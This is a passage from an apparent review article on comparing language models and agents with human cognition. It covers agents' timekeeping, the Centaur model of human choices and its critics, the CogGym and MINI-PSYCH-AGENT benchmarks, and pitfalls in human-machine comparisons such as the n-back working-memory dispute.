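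The agents' remaining accuracy may have come from judging the amount of work in the transcript. In a preliminary study of Claude Code, the number of events in the transcript correlated with the actual time at 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the agents' own estimates.

### Working for a requested time

Asking an agent to work for a set time comes closest to interval production. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko requested durations from one minute to 60 hours and always gave the agents access to a clock. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Astra's result resembles that of a person with a stopwatch. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, Astra appeared to finish the task and then ran a command to wait.

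Fable usually worked too long when asked to work for a short time and stopped too early when asked to work for a long time. This pattern resembles Vierordt's law in humans, but it did not come from an effort to judge time. In runs of the same task, Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, and asking it to work 16 times longer made it work only 1.9 times longer.

The models still differed when each ran in the other's harness. On a log scale like the one used for forecasts, the slope of working time against requested time was about 0.7 higher for Astra than for Fable in both harnesses. Changing the harness changed the slope by only about 0.15.

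An agent with a clock can still lose track of time. In one run, Fable in Codex had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock, started counting from that moment, and answered after 15 minutes.

### Acting on elapsed time

Agents also need to know when information has gone out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote 1,864 conversations in which an assistant looks something up and the user later asks a related question. Each conversation had three versions, with different amounts of time passing before the last question. People decided whether the assistant should look the information up again. For example, it might need to recheck a share price after three hours but not an airline's baggage rules after three minutes.

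The researchers kept only the 3,016 cases in which people clearly preferred one option. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on cases that called for a new lookup with its accuracy on cases that did not, so a model that always looked things up would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%.

Stating the gap in words, such as "2 minutes passed", improved scores by at most 4 percentage points, so the models' main difficulty was acting on the elapsed time rather than working it out. They also looked things up more often in conversations with more turns, even when the gaps were similar. They may have used the number of turns to judge how old the information was. Training five small models on some of the scenarios greatly improved their scores on new ones.

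### Recall or perception

Psychologists distinguish prospective judgements of time, which people know in advance they will have to make, from retrospective ones, which they do not expect. This distinction applies only loosely to agents. An agent asked afterwards must reconstruct the duration from what happened, like a person who did not expect the question, but it can reread its whole transcript. Advance warning lets a person pay attention to time, but it could help a text-only agent without a clock only by leading it to keep track of its output. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* calls forecasts "prospective", but in psychology a prospective judgement concerns time that the person has experienced.

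An agent can also give a plausible duration without using any information about its own run, by recalling statements in its training text about how long work takes people. A personal web page, *coding agents sense of time*, describes Claude Code planning three to four weeks for a feature and finishing it in eleven minutes. The plan may have been reasonable for a human team. A correlation between an agent's forecasts and its working times does not rule out such recall, because tasks that take people longer often require more tokens too.

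However, models adjust their estimates for who is doing the work. In 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whether the question asked about "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for the human than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%. For one large programming project, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 for a person. The models could have made these adjustments because they learned from text that AI works faster.

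### A production test

Asking an agent to act at the right moment would separate recall from timekeeping better than asking for an estimate. Suppose the agent copies a list of random words and must write "stop" after 30 seconds. If the software produces 40 tokens a second in practice trials and reports the elapsed time at the end, the agent could learn that 30 seconds corresponds to 1,200 tokens.

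In the test trials, the software would give no feedback, change the speed without warning, and insert silent pauses on some trials. Half of the trials would include a clock that the agent could check, and the rest would contain no timestamps, file dates or other clues to the time.

The experimenter can control the speed exactly by using simulated time. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes a "token clock", on which writing n tokens takes

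Δt = n / κ

simulated seconds, where κ is the number of tokens per second. Changing κ changes how much the agent writes in a given time, and delays on the company's servers no longer matter.

For a 30-second target, the explanations predict different results:

| What the agent relies on | 40 tokens a second | 80 tokens a second | 80 tokens a second with a 10-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 1,200 tokens, 30 seconds | 1,200 tokens, 15 seconds | 1,200 tokens, 25 seconds |
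| Elapsed time | 1,200 tokens, 30 seconds | 2,400 tokens, 30 seconds | 1,600 tokens, 30 seconds |

With several targets and speeds, researchers could fit the trials without pauses to

ln n = a + b ln T + c ln κ,

where n is the number of tokens before "stop" and T is the target. An agent that counts tokens should have a b of 1 and a c of 0. An agent that tracks elapsed time should have a value of 1 for both. If the agent always stops after a typical length for that kind of text, both should be 0.

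An experimenter could test for recall directly by describing the same word list as a short note on some trials and a legal contract on others, then asking the agent how much time had passed. If the estimates differed when the token count and elapsed time were the same, the description must have influenced them.

Without a clock, c should be close to 0, because nothing in the agent's input reveals the speed. A value near 1 would more likely mean the experimenter had missed a clue than that the model had an internal clock. A b near 1 would still be interesting, because it would mean the agent could measure out its own text. Researchers could then check whether its token counts had the scalar property.

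If the agent has a clock and uses it properly, c should be close to 1. The experimenter could check this by making the clock run 20% fast, since an agent that relied on it would then stop after 25 seconds instead of 30.

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a robot-control model that had to repeat a movement a set number of times and then press a button. The researchers inserted pauses and decided before the test which results would count as evidence that the model relied on elapsed time and which as evidence that it relied on completed repetitions. When the task required three or more repetitions, the model pressed the button after at most one, as it would if it relied on elapsed time. The language-model test should also have criteria fixed in advance, such as treating a c below 0.2 as reliance on tokens and a c above 0.8 as reliance on time.

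## Comparing models with people across many experiments

A single human-like effect is weak evidence that a model behaves like people, because a model can easily match the effect's direction by chance. Testing more models and prompts makes a chance match more likely. For example, testing five models with four versions of a prompt gives 20 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a match by luck, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A model's training text may also include descriptions of famous effects.

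Wu and colleagues describe the literature as strikingly mixed. Some studies find that language models reproduce classic human effects, others find large differences, and most test a few models using their own procedure. Running many experiments makes it less plausible that luck or selection explains the results, provided that researchers report all of them. It also requires a common measure of how closely models resemble people, and the choice of measure can decide the outcome.

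### Four ways to resemble people

Suppose that people and two models answer ten questions, of which questions 1 to 5 are easy and 6 to 10 are hard.

| | Typical person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered wrongly | 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 6 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy on easy and hard questions | 100% and 40% | 60% and 80% | 100% and 40% |
| Error consistency with the typical person | | 0.05 | 0.05 |
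| Accuracy across 20 people, or 20 runs of the model | 50% to 90% | 70% every time | 70% every time |

Both models have the same average accuracy as people. Model A does better on hard questions than on easy ones, the opposite of the human pattern. Model B's accuracy drops as much on hard questions as people's does, but it mostly fails on different questions than people do.

Error consistency measures whether two subjects get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

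κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Model B and the person are both right on questions 1 to 5 and both wrong on question 8, so they agree on 60% of the items. Two subjects with 70% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The error consistency is therefore 0.02/0.42, or about 0.05, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means an identical pattern of right and wrong answers. The measure doesn't take into account which wrong answer each subject gave, so a full comparison would include that too.

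Neither model reproduces the differences between people. Running a model 20 times gives 20 sets of answers but not necessarily anything like 20 participants.

### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

People disagree with one another, so even an ideal model could not match every person. Researchers estimate how much agreement is possible by splitting the participants into two random halves and comparing the halves' average answers. Because each half has only half the participants, they then correct the correlation r upward with the Spearman–Brown formula:

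r_full = 2r / (1 + r).

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the estimated correlation for the full group is 0.89. Squaring this gives an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.79, so a model that reached 0.75 would be close to the best expected score. A perfect model could score slightly above 0.79, because its answers would not contain the sampling noise of a second group of people.

Individual choices have a ceiling as well. Suppose 70% of people choose option A on some trial and nothing in the record distinguishes them from the other 30%. The best prediction is then a 70% probability of A. Researchers often score predictions by the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and the best possible score on this trial is

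−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

A model that scored 0.61 here could not improve, even though it would give the most common answer a probability of only 70%.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to predict people's choices across many experiments, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They first assembled Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments on gambling, learning, memory, planning and other subjects, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They then rewrote each participant's session as text, including the instructions, everything the person saw and every choice, in order.

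They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an existing language model, by training it further on these transcripts. They kept the original network fixed and trained small added components, amounting to 0.15% of its parameters, to predict the human choices but not the rest of the text.

Binz and colleagues held out 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned a typical probability of about 64% to the choice that a person made (a negative log-likelihood of 0.44), compared with about 56% (0.58) for the original Llama and about 57% (0.56) for specialised cognitive models, which psychologists designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared.

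Centaur had an advantage in the comparison because it could adapt to each participant after reading that person's earlier choices, whereas each specialised model used the same parameters for everyone.

New participants in familiar experiments are a fairly easy test, so the researchers also used experiments that were not in the training data:

| Held-out test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
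|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar planning task with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three uncertain options, after training on versions with two options or more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The specialised model's 0.98 is a weak benchmark. Guessing evenly among three options would score 1.10 (ln 3), and the model used parameters fitted to a task with only two options. Centaur's advantage over Llama is more informative, because the two differ only in fine-tuning.

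In all these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. The researchers also let it act alone in three experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game with two uncertain options, it earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8. An equivalence test showed that the difference was within the chosen limit of 3 points. Centaur also explored the less familiar option about as much as people do, unlike GPT-3.

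In the planning task, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, and others work out where each choice leads. Centaur's simulated runs included both strategies and mixtures of the two, so it reproduced some of the variation between individuals as well as the average.

### What the critics tested

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur had learned statistical shortcuts. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best and either removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or removed everything except the participant's sequence of choices.

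Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks after the first two changes, and on two of the four when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. But it did best with the original text in every comparison, so it was using some of the information they had removed.

The instruction to output J is a doubtful test of understanding, because Centaur was trained to predict what a participant would do next. If the record shows someone pressing other keys after being told to press only J, it is sensible to predict that they will continue. The choices-only result is harder to dismiss, but people do repeat themselves, so a person's past choices are legitimate evidence about the next one. The important measure is how much Centaur's predictions improve when it is also given the rest of the text.

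Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using 14 smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Across roughly 30 experiments, they replaced what the participant had seen, and the outcomes, with generic placeholders, but kept the participant's choices and the layout of each transcript. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance. A model that relied only on past choices or on layout should have been largely unaffected.

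The 75.7% probably overstates how much the models rely on content. A model that only lacked information should perform at chance, but these models scored below chance, which suggests that the unfamiliar placeholders also misled them. A second test changed the order of the trials. This made a difference when earlier responses determined which trial came next, but not when trials were independent. That pattern is consistent with a model that follows the structure of the task.

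The Centaur team did not respond when Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. They have since reported, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), that Centaur predicted people better on new tasks outside its training set, with an average improvement of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but weaker evidence against shortcuts, because a habit such as repeating one's last choice could also carry over to new tasks.

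Oh and Gobet's results also suggest that the main weakness of fine-tuned models is transfer to new experiments. All 14 of their fine-tuned models predicted held-out participants in Psych-101 better than the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on 18 new experiments. Most of the fine-tuned models were smaller than that model, which had 14 billion parameters, and their size may account for part of the difference.

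Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Binz and colleagues never subjected Centaur to severe tests, and that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. In their own tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A report in *Science* (2025) says that Centaur can recall more digits and respond faster than people can.

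These failures matter because the amount people can hold in mind affects their behaviour in many other tasks. Centaur could predict choices in Psych-101 well without having this limit, as long as people rarely reached it in those experiments. A manipulation that made people reach the limit would reveal the difference between their behaviour and Centaur's.

### Predicting choices and explaining them

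Even if Centaur passed such tests, it might explain little. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step toward a unified model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and the same method could fit almost any data with regular patterns. Musslick (2025) adds that a model may score well at predicting a participant's next response from the previous ones and still fail to produce plausible behaviour on its own.

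A model that only predicts can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to generate a description of how people were choosing. The proposed strategy was to pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

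The researchers turned this rule into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so people's choices were predictable in ways the rule didn't capture. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A formula that blended the two considerations, instead of switching between them, scored 71.7.

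The blended formula describes how people might weigh the ratings, and psychologists can test it in new experiments. Centaur's predictions showed how much the first rule had missed and where. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate how much of the behaviour in an experiment is predictable at all. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, had nearly the same scores on Psych-101 (0.509 to 0.537). This could mean that the models had reached the limit of what is predictable, but Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the training method could have limited the scores instead.

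### CogGym: the same trial for people and models

Centaur was trained on human data, but CogGym tests models without training them first. Its 258 experiments use text, images or video to test everyday reasoning, such as guessing what someone wants from how they move, judging which event caused another or predicting where an object will fall.

Wu and colleagues put people and models in the same situation by writing each experiment once, as a file in a standard format that specifies the instructions, trials and possible answers. Software turns this file into a web page for people and a prompt for models. An AI agent drafts the file from the original study's materials. A researcher then compares the draft with the original experiment and has the agent correct any differences.

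The researchers gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and ran each trial ten times. Their main score is the R² between the models' average answers and people's. They also measured the distance between the full distributions of answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, R² | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reference, R² | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
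| Best model, distance between distributions | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Human reference, distance between distributions | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

R² alone can make a model look more like people than it is. If people's average ratings for three cases are 20, 50 and 80, and a model's are 50, 60 and 70, the R² is a perfect 1 even though the model's ratings differ much less between cases. Measuring the distance between the distributions would expose this difference.

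For the second measure, the researchers asked the models to state how answers would be distributed, because repeated runs of a model gave almost the same answer every time. This tests what a model can report about variation, even though its own answers barely vary. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that repeated runs of one model on questionnaires differed much less than different models did, so ten runs are more like testing one person ten times than testing ten people.

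Larger models matched people better. Among models with downloadable weights, newer ones had no clear advantage on text or images once the researchers accounted for size. Gemini 3.1 Pro diverged most from people on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. But its results varied widely within a topic, and sometimes between experiments in the same paper, so a topic label such as "causal reasoning" is a poor guide to whether a model will respond as people do.

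Wu and colleagues considered three other explanations for the gap:

- The models might be too good at the tasks. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, Gemini averaged 73% and people 79%, and it resembled people more where it did better relative to them.
- The human data or the conversion might be faulty. When 521 new people repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.
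- The models might know the studies. Gemini could name the exact paper behind 29 of 175 experiments, but how well it recalled a title had no significant relationship with how well it matched the human answers.

The replication is the most useful of these checks, because the new participants used the same web format. It also suggests a lower ceiling than the split halves do. The title test is weaker, since a model may have learned a study's results even if it can't name the paper.

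### Letting agents live with their own choices

Each CogGym trial is independent of the others, but in many experiments an early choice affects what the participant sees later. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turned 25 such tasks into environments where a language-model agent acts and then sees the consequences. The tasks include memory tests, games of trust and bargaining, gambling, and learning from reward. The agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.8 Flash, with either no record of earlier trials or one of four kinds of memory.

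An agent may reach a situation that no participant faced, so there is no human choice to compare with its own. Cao and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network for each task on data from more than 500 people. Given the agent's history, the network estimates the probability that a person would take each action. The agent's score is the average log probability that the network assigns to the actions the agent took. To compare tasks, they rescaled this score so that random choice gets 0 and people held out of the training data get 1.

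An agent can raise this score without becoming more human. On average,

score = −(H + D),

where H is the entropy of the agent's choices (how unpredictable they are) and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choice probabilities are from people's. Suppose people choose "left" 80% of the time. An agent that does exactly the same has a D of 0 and scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. An agent that always chooses "left" scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, which is better.

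This happened in the N-back task, which resembles the letter-matching task that Polti and colleagues gave people. Matches are rare, so always answering "non-match" scores −0.249, which is higher than real people's −0.458. Without memory, the GPT agent answered "non-match" on 96% of trials and had a rescaled score of 1.10, which would rate it as more humanlike than real people. With its full history available, it detected matches much better, but its score fell to 0.98.

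Memory raised the average rescaled score across tasks from 0.66 to 0.89. The researchers could estimate choice probabilities for two of the models. For these two, however, 76% to 95% of the gain under three of the four kinds of memory came from more predictable choices. Under the fourth kind, their choices moved further from people's.

Comparing whole sequences of choices showed differences that the score did not show. In a planning task set in a castle, the GPT agent with full memory scored 1.25 but repeated its first choice of door 96% of the time. Simulated people did so about 50% of the time, with a plausible range of 39% to 63%.

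The researchers also had agents read prepared human-like histories, as models do in Psych-101, instead of making their own. In four tasks, the agents would have chosen differently from those histories in 43% to 53% of decisions. A model tested this way repeatedly has to continue from human choices it would not have made. The weakness of the interactive method is that it compares agents with a model of human behavior, which has to extrapolate when agents do things people rarely do. Asking people to continue from the agents' histories would test those extrapolations.

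### Which version of a model to test

A model's name often covers several versions. The base model has only learned to predict text. Companies then post-train it to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. Most psychological studies of language models use post-trained versions because they are easier to question.

Binz and colleagues compared base models with versions given further training, using Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. They measured how well models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted the human responses. The base model did better in almost every pair. On average, predictions were worse by 0.11 standard deviations after training to follow instructions, 0.14 after training for reasoning and 0.07 after training for vision.

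These differences are small, but they have grown. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the loss rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Post-training rewards correct answers, so it may remove human errors that the base model learned from text.

Post-trained models also tend to give more predictable answers, which could by itself lower their score. But greater predictability alone should not change how often their most probable answer matches people's. That rate fell too, so predictability cannot be the whole explanation. Further training can also make a model more human-like if human choices are the training target, as with Centaur.

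A mismatch between a chatbot and people may therefore come from the chatbot's post-training and be weak evidence about what a model can learn from text. Researchers should try the base version, where one is available, if they want to predict human behaviour. If they want to know how an assistant will act, they should test the assistant itself with the instructions and software it will have when deployed. Base models are unsuitable for some experiments because they may fail to follow the instructions, as the base version of Llama did in Cacioli's study.

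Telling a model whom to imitate did not make it reproduce the differences between people. Binz and colleagues added details about each participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions of that person's choices ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was also small in developmental studies, where age is known to affect behaviour.

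## What makes a comparison between people and machines unfair or misleading

Anyone who judged the base version of Llama by its score on Cacioli's number comparisons would have missed the information in its hidden states. The opposite mistake is to credit a machine with a human ability because it gives a humanlike answer, as GPT-3 did on the twelve classic problems.

### Crediting too much and too little

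Anthropomorphism means crediting machines with human qualities on weak evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for the opposite mistake, "anthropodenial", or dismissing an ability because it does not appear in a recognisably human way. Both mistakes come from treating a score as a direct measure of ability.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) recommends using a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that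 they do know. They may drop toys because they control their hands poorly.

Allowing for a subject's limits can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar, which makes it more likely that the difference from children lies in the capacity for language.

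Firestone gives examples from machine vision of how to make comparisons fairer. Changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier label a picture of a cat "dog". When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers, the changes that still fooled the classifiers also made people say "dog" after a brief look. In another experiment, people worked under the machine's limits. Some classifiers label patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which is less strange given that they must choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

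Sometimes people and machines need different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail when the patch is smaller than a critical size. Classifiers got worse gradually on the same patches, but experimenters had selected those patches by testing people. On patches selected by testing classifiers, the classifiers also failed suddenly. Other differences were harder to attribute to the materials. Nine image networks of that period learned many visual relations but stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial.

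People's own abilities also need checking. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", which combines human-centred definitions of mental abilities with an exaggerated view of how well people do. Some researchers have compared the scores of children tested on a caregiver's lap with those of chimpanzees tested behind Plexiglas with strangers.

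Buckner sees the same bias in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people. Human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes takes in at least 6,000 images, though common sense might count them as one example. The brain may also replay those images many times during sleep. Buckner estimates that the ten minutes should count as tens of thousands of examples. This correction is useful, although thousands of views of one toy are much less varied than thousands of photographs of different objects.

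*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how this bias could affect tests of grammar. Critics might expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. Testing people on the same task helps prevent this. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* makes the same point about a set of virtual tasks based on animal research. The designers assumed that people would find the tasks easy, but the controls or the look of the objects could have made them hard.

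Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of underrating language models. "Auxiliary oversight" is assuming that a failed test always means a missing ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused the failure. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a successful method because people use a different one. A network that had learned a general procedure for addition would be competent at it even if no person adds that way, though a network that had only memorised a table of sums would not. By this standard, Deverett and colleagues' feedforward agent, which timed intervals by moving its gaze, was able to time them whether or not people do it the same way.

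The distinction between competence and performance can be used to excuse any failure, so someone who says that a model has an ability but could not show it should name the obstacle and predict that removing it will improve the score. If the score does not improve, as with Nim, there is less reason to accept the explanation. Millière and Rathkopf also recommend looking inside the model, since that is the most direct way to find the cause of a failure.

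### The n-back dispute

The n-back task is a standard test of working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind and use them. Polti and colleagues had people judge whether each letter matched the one n places earlier. People's performance typically drops sharply when n reaches 3.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Each series had 24 letters and 8 matches, so a subject who always answered "no match" would be right 67% of the time. The researchers mainly used a measure that such a habit cannot raise, called sensitivity or d′:

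d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of matches that the subject reports, and F is the share of non-matches that it reports as matches. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 69% and F is 31%, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. A subject who cannot tell matches from non-matches has a d′ of 0.

GPT-3.5's d′ fell to about 1 at 3-back in three of the four versions of the letter task. Gong and colleagues had chosen a d′ of 1 to mark a subject's limit, so they concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three, strikingly similar to people's. They suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be similar too. But the figure of three depended on their threshold, and they did not test beyond 3-back. GPT-4 did far better on the same test.

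A storage limit was an unlikely explanation from the start, because a language model's input still contains all the earlier letters, which a person would have to remember.

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, asked whether the models were doing the right task. They had each model name the letter it was comparing with the current one, as in "a and k are different", which showed what task the model was doing when it made a mistake. For four of the eight models, the table gives the share of answers that named the correct earlier letter.

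| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

When Qwen was told to do 2-back or 3-back, it did 1-back almost perfectly. In a separate test with short practice series and corrections, it never got two series in a row right in ten attempts. If a person answered this way, a psychologist would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions.

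Gemma started a 2-back series with the correct task but drifted, and by about halfway through it was naming the previous letter more often than the correct one. The more 1-back answers Hu and Lewis then inserted into its record, the more often it continued with 1-back. They think GPT-3.5 drifted in the same way. Psychologists often count keeping to a task as part of working memory, so the drift may still be a working memory failure in a broad sense, but it isn't evidence that the model could hold only three letters.

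Llama 3.1 70B continued to 10-back, where it judged 72% of letters correctly, only slightly better than always answering "different". Its accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt first worked through examples from 1-back up to 10-back. From 1-back to 9-back, it gave the highest probability to answers that followed the instructed rule, which is better evidence than its accuracy that it understood the task.

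Hu and Lewis also had models list all the recent letters before each answer, which greatly improved even the weakest models' scores. They did not count this as a fair version of the task, because people would not have time to recite the letters.

The drift problem has returned in newer work. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, showed models a series of grids, each with an X in one square, and asked whether the X was in the same place as one, two or three grids earlier. The probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B and its vision version gave to "match" fitted the 1-back rule best, even when the instructions asked for a comparison two or three grids back. The paper also offers a possible explanation for the odd 2023 result that GPT-3.5 did better with larger grids. In a small grid, the X often returns to a recent square, and these repeats interfered with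 the tested models' answers.

Gong, who also led the 2023 study, returned to the letter task in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), testing 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained correct answers for all earlier letters, so models could not copy their own mistakes. Gong checked which n-back rule best fitted each model's answers. The instructed rule fitted best in 76 of 90 cases, and the exceptions were all small models at 4-back or beyond.

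Sensitivity still fell, from a median of 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back. Like people, the models made most of their errors on lures, which are letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. At 2-back, they wrongly answered "match" to 79% of lures one place off and 4% of other non-matches. So some of the similarity to people remains when models do the right task.

Gong also looked inside the models and found that they had the information needed for the right answer but made little use of it. Transformers find earlier text with attention heads, components that give each earlier position a weight and collect information from those with the highest weights. When a model missed a true match at 2-back, its most important heads had usually still given the correct letter's line at least as much weight as the lines next to it. They had given a neighboring line more weight in only 16% of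 these misses. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the model's own answers barely separated them.

Gong attributes the errors to interference from the other letters. Partly erasing the identity of those letters from the models' internal activity raised d′ by a median of 0.60, while sharpening the attention of the main heads raised it by 0.05. The first figure may overstate the role of interference, because the procedure spared only the correct earlier letter, which meant a model no longer had to work out which position counted. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found supporting evidence in a different task, in which models retrieved information less accurately as interference increased.

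The 2023 study correctly reported that performance falls as n grows, but its explanation, a human-like capacity of three, was poor. The 2024 study found a serious flaw in that explanation, though misunderstanding the task does not account for every error.

### Familiar material, answer formats and practice

Published experiments may be in a model's training data, but changing them can also change what they test. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. One group found that language models matched or beat average people on these puzzles. Another group rearranged the alphabet and found that the models did worse, which it took as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The first group replied that the rearranged version requires counting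 through an unfamiliar sequence, which those models did badly without a programming tool.

Both people and machines have to keep track of positions in a rearranged alphabet, but people may find this easier because they can look back at it. A machine's lower score on changed material could therefore come from no longer being able to use a memorised answer, or from the added difficulty of tracking positions. Researchers could test this by printing each letter's position beside it. If the score recovered, counting was probably the obstacle.

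The format of the answer can create a similar obstacle. Hu and Frank (2024), whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also skipped the question and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences. The probabilities often showed more grammatical ability than the answers did, because judging a sentence's grammar is a separate skill from following it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which ask what someone will do when they have not noticed a change. A base model may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the correct ending a higher probability.

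A model's probabilities are a good way to find out what it has learned, but they are less useful for predicting what an assistant will do, because users see its answers rather than the probabilities.

Models may also need more computation than a test allows. One experimental model can process a question repeatedly before answering. Given a sentence about lamps made of glow sticks in jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big", it favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Stopping it early would have made it seem unable to find the answer.

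A comparison can also mislead when people and models get unequal practice. In a study by Lakretz and colleagues, people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no introduction to the task. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The models may have learned from the examples, just as people may have learned from their training.

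### Wording and sample size

Testing a model with only one prompt can give a misleading impression of how it compares with people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Playing well requires anticipating the employer. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 had an average payoff of 18.5, well below people's. When it was prompted to predict the employer's move first, its average payoff rose to 27.8, which was not significantly different from people's.

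The higher payoff also does not show that the model predicted the employer well. Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4 with the new prompt, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking earned more, so some of the improvement may have come from switching.

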